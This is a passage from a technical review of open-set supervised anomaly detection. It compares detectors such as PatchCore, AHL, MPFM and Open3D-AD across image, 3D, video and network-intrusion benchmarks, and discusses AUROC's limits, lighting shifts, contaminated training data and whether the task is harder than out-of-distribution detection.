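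Hyper-Kvasir is the clear exception, where all three detectors that use labels far outperform PatchCore. But its unseen classes can be closely related to the seen one, because two of the four are grades of the same disease. A factory with labelled scratches can't assume that dents are as closely related to scratches.

The estimate could be off because the hard setting weights the anomaly classes differently, and because part of PatchCore's score may come from its larger network. A simple check would be to run PatchCore on ResNet-18 features with the hard-setting test sets.

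### What AUROC hides

Both Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues argue that labelled anomalies help reduce false alarms. But their main results are AUROCs, which don't measure how many anomalies a detector catches at a false-alarm rate that a factory would accept.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of faulty parts at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the first scores 90% of faulty parts above every good part and the other 10% below every good part. The second scores every faulty part above 90% of the good parts and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches 90% of the faulty parts and the second catches none.

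Even a very high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches many anomalies at a low false-positive rate. If the AUROC is A and the false-positive rate is f, the share of anomalies caught is at least 1 − (1 − A)/f. At f = 1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.992 is guaranteed to catch only 20% of the anomalies, and one with an AUROC of 0.982 might catch none. Real detectors usually do much better than this minimum, but you can't tell how much better from the published AUROCs.

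Many of the test sets are also too small to measure performance at such a low rate. The MVTec AD categories have between 12 and 60 normal test images each. Carpet has 28, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 3.6%. BrainMRI and HeadCT have 25 normal test scans each, so each false alarm adds 4 percentage points. The larger collections, such as Optical with 3,500 normal test images, could be used for this measurement.

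Small test sets also make comparisons between near-perfect scores unreliable. With ten labels in the general setting, MPFM scored 0.999 on HeadCT and DPDL scored 0.981. One normal scan that outranks half of the anomalous scans lowers the AUROC by 1/25 × 1/2, or 0.02, so a single scan could account for the whole difference. MPFM also scored 0.999 on SDD and 0.992 on both Optical and AITEX, so a better detector could score only slightly higher on these datasets.

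AITEX's training and test sets may also contain pieces of the same photographs. The original collection has 245 photographs, while the benchmark has 2,439 images, so each photograph must supply several. If a random split puts some of these in training and others in the test set, normal test images will closely resemble training images. That would raise the scores of every detector, with or without labels.

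### Tuning and copied results

As with MPFM, test anomalies may have influenced the choice of hyperparameters for AHL, so the reported AUROCs may be somewhat optimistic. Zhu and colleagues tried different numbers of normal clusters and lengths of score history in the general setting. They recommend three clusters and a history of five passes, and use these as defaults in all their experiments.

A factory could tune its detector only on seen anomalies, for example by holding back five of its ten labelled scratches. If the true AUROC is 0.9, an estimate from five anomalies has a standard error of about 0.09 by a standard approximation, even with unlimited normal images. That error is larger than most of the differences between detectors.

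PatchCore-style detectors have settings too, such as the size of the memory bank, so tuning on test anomalies can flatter normal-only detectors as well.

Copied results distort comparisons in other ways too. In Wang and colleagues' tables, the AHL column gives the better of AHL's DRA and DevNet versions on each dataset. For ELPV with one label, for example, it gives the DevNet version's 0.828 instead of the DRA version's 0.723. This makes AHL look stronger than either version is alone, so the tables understate MPFM's lead over each version.

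The hard-setting table by Zhu and colleagues seems to contain a mistake. Its ten-label scores for MLEP, an older detector, are identical to the scores Wang and colleagues report for DRA, including the standard deviations. Wang and colleagues report much lower scores for MLEP, such as 0.571 instead of 0.844 on Hyper-Kvasir.

### Unseen defects on industrial parts in 3D

*Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of labels, because it tests versions of one detector with and without them. It introduces Open-Industry, a collection of 3D scans of washers, pins, screws, nuts and similar parts from real production lines. The researchers scanned each part on a turntable with a projector and two cameras, which gave about 90,000 points. The defects are bulges, hollows, scratches, scars and deformations, and they cover on average 1.2% of a part's points.

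The paper describes 20 categories of parts, each with 100 normal and 60 defective examples. But its totals of 1,500 normal and 900 defective examples match 15 categories, and the results also list 15.

The study's own detector, Open3D-AD, builds on PatchCore. It describes the local shape around sampled points by the angles between nearby surface directions. It stores features from normal parts in one memory bank and features from labelled and simulated defects in another. A defective part is mostly undamaged surface, so many of its features look normal. Open3D-AD therefore finds the closest match in the defect bank for each feature in the normal bank, and removes that match from the defect bank.

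The score of a point is

(1 − 0.3 s_A) × s_N,

where s_N is its weighted distance from the normal bank and s_A its weighted distance from the defect bank. The part's score is that of its highest-scoring point. If s_N is 1, a point close to a known defect, with s_A = 0.5, scores 0.85, and one further away, with s_A = 2, scores 0.4.

This rule could miss very unusual defects. A point at distance 4 from both banks would score (1 − 1.2) × 4 = −0.8, which is lower than the score of 0 for a point that exactly matches normal data. Whether such distances occur depends on how the features are scaled. Other points at the edge of the defect might still reveal it.

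The study tested detectors on unseen defect types after training with five or ten labelled samples per class. It also adapted DevNet and DRA to 3D data with two pretrained networks, Point-MAE and Point-BERT. The table gives mean AUROC for ranking whole parts and for ranking individual points. The point-level score measures how well a detector locates defects.

| Detector | Parts, five labels | Parts, ten labels | Points, five labels | Points, ten labels |
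|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet, Point-MAE | 0.572 | 0.587 | 0.506 | 0.513 |
| DevNet, Point-BERT | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| DRA, Point-MAE | 0.642 | 0.708 | 0.544 | 0.557 |
| DRA, Point-BERT | 0.671 | 0.685 | 0.513 | 0.520 |
| Open3D-AD | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.705 | 0.763 |

Open3D-AD led by a wide margin, but little of that lead came from labels. A normal-only version of the detector scored 0.831 on whole parts, well above every version of DevNet and DRA. Adding the defect bank and enlarging the normal bank raised the score to 0.832, adding simulated defects left it at 0.832, and removing the overlapping features raised it to 0.844. The total gain of 0.013 is about twice the normal-only version's standard deviation of 0.006.

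How the banks select their features mattered more. With five labels, keeping all the features gave 0.801, lower than the normal-only score, and selecting features at random gave 0.813.

More labels didn't help Open3D-AD find defective parts. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 with five labels to 0.827 with ten, slightly below the normal-only version. On heavy washers it fell from 0.771 to 0.694. Yet the extra labels clearly helped Open3D-AD locate defects. The AUROC for finding defective parts may have fallen because a part's score depends on a single point, so one undamaged point that resembles a labelled defect can make a good part look faulty.

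The study also used two older collections, Real3D-AD and Anomaly-ShapeNet, with two or four labels per class. Going from two labels to four lowered Open3D-AD's AUROC on whole objects from 0.729 to 0.724 on Real3D-AD and from 0.867 to 0.862 on Anomaly-ShapeNet. Both drops are smaller than the variation between runs. These collections have only four normal training examples per category, so they don't match the usual case, where normal data are plentiful and labelled anomalies are rare.

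### Open-set detection in video

In video, detectors that learn from a few labels also compete with large general-purpose models. A surveillance detector might be trained on recordings of ordinary street life and a few labelled fights, but it also has to detect robberies and fires. A general-purpose model may be able to recognise all of these from its pretraining.

*Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) names MLEP as the first open-set method for video. MLEP learns features in which a margin separates normal events from the few labelled anomalies. A later method uses a normalising flow to generate artificial anomalous features, similar to the simulated defects that the image detectors train on.

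UBnormal, released in 2022, was the first benchmark for the task. Its scenes are computer-generated, so its makers could stage dangerous events and mark the anomalous pixels exactly. The anomaly types in the test videos don't appear in the training videos, which makes it similar to the hard setting for images. It has 543 videos with 236,902 frames and 22 types of anomaly.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues described open-set detection as an active field with high practical value. Gao, Yang and colleagues wrote in *The Evolution of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) that open-set detection "is gradually being replaced" by training-free and instruction-tuned models.

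LAVAD is a typical training-free detector. It splits a video into short clips, and an image model describes the frames. A second model compares the descriptions with the images to remove errors, and a language model then estimates from the text how likely an anomaly is. Instruction tuning instead trains a large model, or smaller modules attached to it, on abnormal videos paired with descriptions or questions and answers.

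The survey by Gao and colleagues gives scores for both kinds of model on UCF-Crime (13 types of crime and accident) and XD-Violence (six types of violent event). The open-set detector in the table, the one with the normalising flow, had labels for nine of the 13 types on UCF-Crime and four of the six on XD-Violence. Average precision is the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Detector | Kind | UCF-Crime, AUROC | XD-Violence, average precision |
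|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-based detector | Open-set | 0.801 | 0.696 |
| LAVAD | Training-free | 0.803 | 0.620 |
| SUVAD | Training-free | 0.839 | 0.701 |
| VERA | Training-free | 0.866 | – |
| Holmes-VAU | Instruction-tuned | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| VADLlama | Instruction-tuned | 0.918 | – |

The general models did better overall, but they are several years newer than the open-set detector and much larger. Some methods called "training-free" also use training data. VERA refines its questions with training videos, and SUVAD uses them to list normal events. Instruction-tuned models learn from examples of anomalies, which may include the types that count as unseen for the open-set detector.

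Older open-set methods also remain competitive on some simpler datasets. On Avenue, a small collection of campus footage, MLEP scored 0.928 in 2019, higher than the best training-free score in the survey, 0.893.

UBnormal would allow a more direct test, but the survey's tables have no UBnormal scores for open-set, training-free or instruction-tuned detectors. Normal-only detectors scored between 0.564 and 0.718 on it. An open-vocabulary detector, which learns from labelled anomalies and also names the type of event, scored 0.629. The best normal-only detector therefore beat one that used labels, as PatchCore did on ELPV.

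The case for replacing open-set methods therefore rests partly on the general models' ability to explain why an event is suspicious and to let users change the definition of an anomaly by rewriting a prompt. But these models cost much more to run and can describe events that didn't happen. SlowFastVAD reduces the cost by calling its large model only when a small, fast detector finds a suspicious clip. Gao and colleagues themselves list open-set detection among the directions for future research, because current systems struggle with the full variety of unseen anomalies.

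## When normal data change or an adversary picks the anomalies

Most of the experiments so far tested detectors on normal data that closely resembled the training examples, and on anomalies from a fixed collection. Neither condition is guaranteed in a working factory, where replacing a lamp or moving a camera changes how good parts look from then on. The detector should ignore that change and still flag a dent, even though its training photographs include no examples of either.

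New lighting and a dent can both count as covariate shift, so classifying a change as covariate shift doesn't settle whether a detector should ignore it. The lighting is harmless and the dent is a fault only because of the factory's purpose.

### A good nut under a new lamp

Suppose a feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for good nuts, and the detector scores each nut by its distance from 3. A threshold of 1.29 flags 1% of good nuts. If dents raise the feature by 2 on average, it also catches 92% of dented nuts.

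A new lamp then raises the feature by 1.5 for every nut. A photograph of a typical undamaged nut now has the value 4.5, three standard deviations from the original mean, so the detector rejects it. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 66%.

Dented nuts still score higher than good ones under the new lamp, averaging 6.5 against 4.5, so the AUROC is still above 0.99. Even a test set with equal numbers of photographs from both lamps gives an AUROC of about 0.94. A reader could not tell from either figure that the old threshold now rejects two-thirds of the good nuts.

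Loosening the boundary to a threshold of 2.5 would reduce false alarms under the new lamp to about 2% of good nuts, but the detector would then catch only 16% of dented nuts under the old lamp. A separate threshold for each lamp avoids this trade-off, provided the factory notices the change and photographs enough good nuts under the new lamp to set its threshold. Separate thresholds can't help if the new lamp also makes dents harder to see.

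### Darker and smaller photographs

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) measured both kinds of damage on MVTec LOCO, a set of photographs of five products, such as juice bottles and boxes of pushpins. Its "logical" anomalies are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. For each test photograph, they randomly chose one of seven conditions: leaving it unchanged, darkening it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinking its contents by 5%, 10% or 15%. They repeated this random assignment 100 times.

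The table shows mean AUROC on unchanged photographs, on each of the six altered conditions scored separately, and on the random mixture. The first four detectors compare a test photograph with normal data.

| Detector | Unchanged | Altered, scored separately | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
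| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

As in the example with the new lamp, SALAD's main problem is that its scores shift between conditions. It still ranks photographs fairly well within one condition, but it loses another 0.233 when conditions are mixed. Using a separate threshold for each condition could recover that part of the loss. CSAD loses 0.227 even within single conditions, which no choice of thresholds can recover.

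Efe and Temizel's own detector is a classifier trained to tell normal photographs from copies with added anomalies. A language model proposed 20 kinds of anomaly for each product from a written description, and an image editor added them to the photographs. The classifier does not compare test photographs with stored normal data. It lost only 0.007 in the mixed test, although its training included neither darkening nor shrinking.

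One explanation is that the original and the edited photograph share the same lighting, so brightness doesn't help the classifier tell them apart. But this is also how a classifier comes to miss unseen anomalies, as in the blood-pressure example. If it has learned to ignore whatever its anomalies share with normal data, it could ignore a change in those features whether a new lamp or a new fault caused it.

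Efe and Temizel didn't separately test real anomalies outside the list of generated types, so their results don't show whether the classifier misses them. They also didn't isolate the cause of the classifier's stability. Its large pretrained network might help, and so might the blurred and noisy photographs used in its training.

### Subtracting the effect of the lighting

Another approach is to keep the comparison with normal data but remove the effect of harmless changes. Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, alter the brightness, colour and background of normal photographs and record how the features of each one move. From these movements they estimate 32 directions in a space of 768 features. If the columns of V are these directions and r is the difference between a patch's features and the features expected of a normal patch, the detector replaces r with

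r′ = r − VVᵀr.

If there are two features and lighting affects only the first, removing the effect of lighting turns a difference of (3, 4) into (0, 4). This preserves a dent that shows up as (0, 4) but erases one that shows up as (3, 0).

The second case is a real concern. On photographs of aero-engine blades, 42% of the squared length of r lay along the 32 directions, for defective and undamaged patches alike, compared with about 4% expected for 32 random directions. The same directions held 58% of the squared length of the average difference between defective and undamaged patches. The features that respond to lighting are therefore largely the ones that reveal defects, so direction alone can't separate lighting changes from defects.

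The subtraction still raised the AUROC on the blades from 0.867 to 0.910, because it shrank the differences for defective and undamaged patches by similar proportions while removing more of the effect of changed lighting. Cao and colleagues report 0.685 for PatchCore and 0.803 for Dinomaly, another normal-only detector. On MVTec AD, those two detectors score 0.991 and 0.997.

This test uses real changes in lighting, background and viewpoint, but they don't explain the whole gap between the two collections. NFAD scored 0.906 on blades photographed under the training conditions, compared with 0.990 on MVTec AD, so the blades seem to be harder even without a shift. NFAD's 0.910 is the mean of four AUROCs, each from a single condition, so like the middle column of the previous table, it doesn't show whether one threshold would work for all four conditions.

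### From one texture to another

When a factory switches to a new product, its normal data change completely, but the factory can easily photograph good examples of the new product. Zhu and colleagues used five textures from MVTec AD to test whether training a detector on old defects still helps after such a change. They trained AHL and DRA on one texture, including its labelled anomalies, and then for ten more passes on normal images of another texture, without any labelled anomalies from the new texture.

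The table gives AHL's AUROC on the new texture, with the difference from DRA in brackets.

| New texture | Trained on carpet | Trained on grid | Trained on leather | Trained on tile | Trained on wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | – | 0.979 (+0.146) | 1.000 (+0.079) | 1.000 (+0.070) | 0.998 (+0.081) |
| Grid | 0.959 (−0.024) | – | 1.000 (+0.076) | 1.000 (+0.060) | 0.973 (+0.057) |
| Leather | 0.963 (−0.025) | 0.998 (0.000) | – | 1.000 (+0.006) | 0.998 (−0.002) |
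| Tile | 0.943 (+0.026) | 0.982 (+0.011) | 1.000 (+0.042) | – | 0.999 (+0.044) |
| Wood | 0.995 (+0.002) | 0.989 (+0.004) | 1.000 (+0.028) | 1.000 (+0.052) | – |

AHL did better than DRA on 16 of the 20 pairs, worse on three and the same on one, and averaged 0.989 to DRA's 0.952. This gain of 0.037 is more than twice its gain over DRA on unseen classes in the hard setting. The two larger of its three losses came from detectors trained on carpet. Zhu and colleagues suggest that what AHL learns from one texture's anomalies can bias it on another texture.

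Surprisingly, AHL reached 1.000 on carpet after training on the defects of leather or tile, but only 0.953 after training on carpet's own defects. Training on other textures' defects should not give a better score, and the paper doesn't explain why it did. The test is also easier than the name "novel domains" suggests, because a new texture doesn't always have new kinds of defect. Carpet and leather, for example, both have cuts and colour stains.

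### Anomalies hidden among the normal data

The normal training data can also contain anomalies from the start. Detectors usually treat every unlabelled example as normal, so if inspectors overlooked some dented nuts, the detector learns to treat those dents as normal. According to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), completely clean training data are rare in practice.

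The harm this does depends on how closely the detector's description of normal data follows individual examples. In PatchCore's memory bank, one stored dent is enough to give a similar dent a distance near zero. PatchCore also selects patches that are far apart to store, and *TailedCore* (2025) shows that this selection favours anomalous patches.

A density is less sensitive to single examples. Suppose good nuts follow one bell curve, dented nuts overlooked in the training data follow a distant one of the same width, and the detector flags the 1% of good nuts with the lowest density. Typical dented nuts then pass only if they make up more than about 3.5% of the training data. Prototypes can lower that limit, because a small group of nuts can get its own prototype. Ten unusual nuts among a thousand were enough in the earlier example, and the same arithmetic applies if those ten are dented.

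Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, found a similar pattern when they added attack records, equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal data, to the training data of eleven detectors for a water-treatment plant. Detectors based on distances or local densities degraded most, while several that describe the data more coarsely remained fairly stable. A detector's results with clean training data didn't predict how well it would perform when trained on the contaminated data.

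Zhou and colleagues measured the harm in IMPACT, their open-set detector that looks for anomalies hidden in its normal training data. These made up 2% of the training data in their experiments. The table compares three ways of handling the suspected anomalies in brain recordings of seizures.

| Suspected anomalies | General setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as normal | 0.714 | 0.708 |
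| Removed | 0.826 | 0.726 |
| Relabelled as anomalies | 0.829 | 0.757 |

Removing the suspects accounted for nearly all of the improvement in the general setting. In the hard setting, relabelling them helped more than removing them, perhaps because some belonged to classes without labelled examples. The seizure data are an extreme case, since removing the suspects raised the AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.041 on the other seven datasets in the general setting.

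Zhou and colleagues explain that hidden anomalies mainly make a detector miss anomalies that resemble them. Experiments with PatchCore fit this explanation. *SoftPatch+* (2024) reports catastrophic losses in performance as the share of defective training images grew, when the same images also appeared in the test set. The losses were much milder at 10% contamination when the defective training images were not in the test set.

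Filtering the training data has its own risk, because a filter strict enough to remove an overlooked dent may also remove the rare good nuts that a detector most needs to learn. SoftPatch, an earlier method, discards the 15% of patches that look most unusual. *TailedCore* found that this rule removed most of the patches from products that had only a few photographs.

### Withholding whole kinds of attack

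In computer security, unlike in factories and hospitals, an attacker chooses which anomaly comes next. If a detector catches nine kinds of attack and misses the tenth, its average detection rate over the ten kinds is 90%, but an attacker who discovers the gap will use the tenth kind every time. Unseen attacks are therefore not a random sample of possible attacks, and the average over unseen classes, which papers on OSAD usually report, can overstate how well a detector will work.

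Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained classifiers on ordinary network traffic and five families of attack, then tested whether they could detect a sixth. The test was repeated with a different family withheld each time. The data describe each network connection by features such as the number, size and timing of its packets. Zaro set every threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary traffic and averaged the results over five runs.

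All four classifiers caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families in their training data. The table shows the share of each withheld family that they caught. The random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the next two are neural networks. The isolation forest trained only on ordinary traffic.

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest |
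|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

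All four classifiers caught every withheld distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target. Zaro attributes this to the ordinary denial-of-service attacks still in the training data, which produce similar traffic. When the ordinary attacks were withheld instead, the random forest and XGBoost caught at least 97% of them, but the two neural networks caught only about 4%. The random forest caught 76% of withheld attacks on average but only 48% of port scans, in which someone probes a network for open services. XGBoost averaged 40% and caught only 4% of the family it detected worst. Attackers can't always use the family a classifier detects worst, though, since someone who wants to flood a server can't do so by guessing passwords.

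The results also depended heavily on chance. The random forest detected more than 80% of withheld port scans in two runs and at most 26% in the other three, depending on the random sample of training data and the model's random seed. Each run had only 221 test examples for botnets and 32 for web attacks.

The isolation forest did worse on average than every classifier, unlike PatchCore, which beat detectors with labels in some cases. Ordinary network traffic contains many strange but harmless connections, and an attack raises an alarm only if it looks stranger than 99% of ordinary connections. The isolation forest's mean AUROC was still 0.88. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans but caught only about 10% of them, so in practice a detector with a high AUROC can miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate.

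In another version of the experiment, Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. The false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. This drift was far smaller than in the example with the new lamp, but security staff would still have to handle about 50% more false alarms than intended.

Zaro had first planned to use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones. The classifiers still caught between 91% and 99.7% of attacks moderately altered to evade detection, far more than they caught of the withheld families, which suggests that altered attacks are poor stand-ins. The anomalies AHL holds back in its rehearsal may be poor stand-ins too when they come from the same class as the rest.

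These classifiers had up to 15,000 examples of each attack family, so a shortage of labels doesn't explain their failures, but a lack of variety among the attacks might. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model on 700 classes of attack on electrical substations. The model reached at least 80% accuracy on every withheld attack and raised no false alarms on the normal test data. With so many classes in training, a withheld attack probably closely resembles one of them, as the distributed attacks did in Zaro's experiment.

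Anomaly detection may be unable to catch some new attacks. A zero-day attack exploits a weakness that defenders don't yet know about. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) argues that researchers wrongly assume such attacks must also cause unusual behaviour. If an attack produces ordinary-looking traffic, a detector that monitors only traffic has no basis for flagging it.

### Poisoned labels

An adversary might also influence the training data. If records of one kind of attack enter the training set as normal, the detector learns to accept that kind, just as it learns to accept an overlooked dent. Unlike an accidental error, which creates a blind spot at random, an adversary can choose a blind spot that is useful to them. The detector can still work well on everything else, so its average score may barely change.

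Correct labels can also make a detector miss anomalies. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, correctly labelled shirts made Deep SAD miss most of the boots. In principle, an adversary who could influence which real incidents staff investigate and label could weaken the detection of a different kind of attack in the same way, and staff reviewing the labels would find no mistakes.

Comparing the old and new detectors on each known kind of attack before every update would reveal some of this damage, which a single average could hide. The comparison needs test records that the adversary couldn't have altered. Ozbek and colleagues kept their validation and test data clean, but warn that this may be optimistic, because the fault that corrupts the training records can corrupt those data too.

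## Is the task harder than out-of-distribution detection?

Researchers rarely say outright that open-set supervised anomaly detection (OSAD) is harder than out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Ding and colleagues say only that the two tasks have different aims and that OOD models train without true anomalies. OSAD can easily seem harder because defects can be tiny, labelled examples are few, and training on those few can make a detector miss other defects.

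*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) comes closest to answering this question. It says that "discriminative modeling might be easy for OOD detection or OSR settings", where the training data have class labels, but that "the lack of labels makes AD, ND (OCC) challenging". OSR is open-set recognition, AD is anomaly detection, ND is novelty detection and OCC is one-class classification, or learning from a single class.

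The survey's argument that a detector trained on one class can collapse and give every input the same output applies to normal-only detectors but not to OSAD. In OSAD, ten labelled scratches rule out this collapse. If Deep SAD mapped scratched parts to its centre along with the good ones, the anomaly term in its loss would be infinite. If DevNet gave every part a score of 0, each scratched part would add 5 to its loss.

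Nobody seems to have argued that OSAD in general is harder than out-of-distribution detection, but researchers have separately made four points that can be combined into an argument for it: anomalies differ only subtly from normal data, normal data often lack class labels, labelled anomalies bias a detector, and a few anomalies represent the rest poorly.

"Harder" can mean that the lowest error any detector could reach with the available data is higher, or that the detectors people actually train make more errors.

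### Subtle defects and near-OOD inputs

Ding and colleagues point out that real defects and lesions usually share most of their features with normal images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes OOD test sets as containing "highly diverse unknown data". A small dent in a nut seems harder to detect than a house number among photographs of animals.

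However, some OOD inputs are subtle too. Researchers call inputs that resemble the known classes near-OOD, and those that look very different far-OOD. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a near-OOD collection from labelling mistakes in ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reviewed 2,597 photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside all 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that the original dataset labels as an electric ray. In 55% of the photographs, the object is a close relative of the class in the original label, such as a different breed of the same animal.

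The researchers tested EVA02-L, a large image classifier, on this collection and 14 others, with ImageNet photographs as the normal data. The table gives the best result from 21 detection methods for each collection and measure. The last column is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold rejects 5% of normal images. The near and far labels follow common usage, since the paper doesn't sort the collections this way.

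| Collection | Usual label | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.988 | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 0.941 | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| SSB hard | Near | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 0.842 | 65.0% |

Near-OOD detection can therefore be very difficult. Even the best of the models and methods in the study missed 51% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

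The labels "near" and "far" don't fully predict difficulty, though. The detector did better on NINCO than on Textures, perhaps because the full Textures collection contains some images of known ImageNet classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong. Every image in NINCO was checked to avoid this.

A subtle difference isn't always hard to detect, either, because difficulty also depends on how much normal data vary. Suppose normal data and anomalies follow bell curves on one feature with the same standard deviation σ, and the anomalies' mean is higher by Δ. If the feature is the anomaly score, then

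AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A dent that shifts the feature by only 1 gives an AUROC of 0.998 if good nuts have a standard deviation of 0.25. A fox that shifts it by 10 gives only 0.81 if photographs of dogs have a standard deviation of 8. This fits PatchCore's AUROC of 0.992 on MVTec AD, where the defects are often small but good parts look much alike.

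### Why published AUROCs can't rank the tasks

Published scores don't settle which task is harder, because the answer changes with the datasets compared. OSAD looks harder when MPFM's AUROC of 0.816 on unseen fabric defects in AITEX is compared with the OOD detection score of 0.967 on NINCO, but easier when MPFM's 0.966 on unseen carpet defects is compared with the 0.842 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

These comparisons don't isolate the difficulty of the task, because the images and the network differ too. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best AUROC was 0.742 with ResNet50 and 0.10 higher with EVA02-L, a newer and larger classifier, on the same task. MPFM uses ResNet-18, which is even smaller than ResNet50. The OOD scores are also somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 methods using results on the test images.

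The mix of anomalies also matters, because a test set with a larger share of obvious ones gives a higher pooled AUROC. No single mix is correct for the task as a whole.

Which of two collections is harder can depend on the measure, even with the same classifier and the same normal data. EVA02-L was also tested on IN1k-OOD, another of the 15 collections. By AUROC, which summarises performance across all false-alarm rates, IN1k-OOD was slightly harder than Fi-ImageNet-1k (0.833 against 0.842). At a particular false-alarm rate, however, Fi-ImageNet-1k was harder, because EVA02-L missed 65% of its OOD images, compared with 48% of those in IN1k-OOD.

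### Missing class labels

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists the use of labels as a main difference between anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Anomaly detectors typically train on normal samples alone, while OOD detectors train on labelled categories. Yang and colleagues add that a detector can use a classifier only if it has several known classes.

A common OOD method shows why this matters. A classifier computes an output z_k for each class k and converts the outputs into probabilities,

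p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The method flags an input if its highest class probability is low. A classifier for nuts, screws and cables might give a good nut probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and a bottle cap 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The method would flag the bottle cap because it fits no class well. With only one class, the softmax formula becomes exp(z)/exp(z), which is 1 for every input, so the method can't detect anomalies.

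Clustering can partly make up for missing class labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) clustered unlabelled images and treated the clusters as classes. This let them use standard OOD methods that need labels, and their results compared favourably with the best existing ones. A factory could do the same with unsorted photographs of nuts and screws, though the clusters might help much less if they reflected lighting instead of the type of part.

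One objection to this premise is that an OOD detector must also classify known inputs accurately. The two goals can conflict if training the detector changes the classifier. But the 21 methods that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested leave the classifier unchanged and only compute a score from its outputs or features, so they don't reduce its accuracy on the inputs they accept. The extra requirement therefore doesn't always make OOD detection harder.

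It is also unclear how much class labels help. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) said this question "has yet to be rigorously explored in the field".

*OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that covers both tasks, notes that anomaly detectors can handle OOD detection by ignoring the class labels, but OOD methods can't be applied to MVTec AD. This asymmetry shows that the methods need different information, not that MVTec AD is harder. PatchCore's near-perfect score on MVTec AD suggests that it isn't harder.

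OSAD does provide labels of another kind, which can be used to turn it into a form of OOD detection. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which analyses tissue images, treats healthy tissue and several known anomalies as the known classes, and all other anomalies as OOD. Both known and OOD anomalies count as alarms. Similarly, a factory could train a classifier on "good" and "scratched", then flag parts that are scratched or fit neither class. Wang and colleagues also call unseen anomalies "out-of-distribution" in the DPDL paper. If OSAD is a type of OOD detection, the claim can only mean that it is harder than the more common types.

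### Labels that mislead

The third premise is more specific to OSAD. Training on labelled anomalies can make a detector miss unseen ones, as when labelled shirts made Deep SAD miss most of the boots. An ordinary OOD detector doesn't train on true anomalies, so it avoids this risk.

But a factory that has ten scratched parts can still leave them out and train any detector it could have trained on good parts alone, so having labels can't raise the lowest achievable error. The shirts did harm because of how Deep SAD used them.

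This argument is less helpful in practice because the factory doesn't know when to ignore its labels, since it has no dented parts on which to test both options. Always ignoring the labels would be safe, but the detector would lose whatever it could learn from them about scratches.

A compromise is to run two detectors, one with labels and one without, and flag a part if either does. If each detector is allowed half the permitted false alarms, the total stays within the limit. In the blood-pressure example, the normal-only detector caught 98% of patients with low pressure at a false-positive rate of 5%. At 2.5%, it flags pressures more than 22.4 away from 120, so the combination still catches 96% of those patients.

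The loss isn't always this small. If a detector scores a few normal samples above most anomalies, halving its allowed false-positive rate could make it miss many anomalies. Still, the combination always catches at least as many unseen anomalies as the normal-only detector does at half the false-positive rate. The bias is therefore a problem with particular training methods, not an unavoidable part of OSAD.

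### Ten scratches or thousands of outside images

The last premise is that OOD detectors can train on far more varied outliers than OSAD detectors. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure in 2019. They argued that detectors should train on random images from the internet, because these are almost unlimited and probably not normal.

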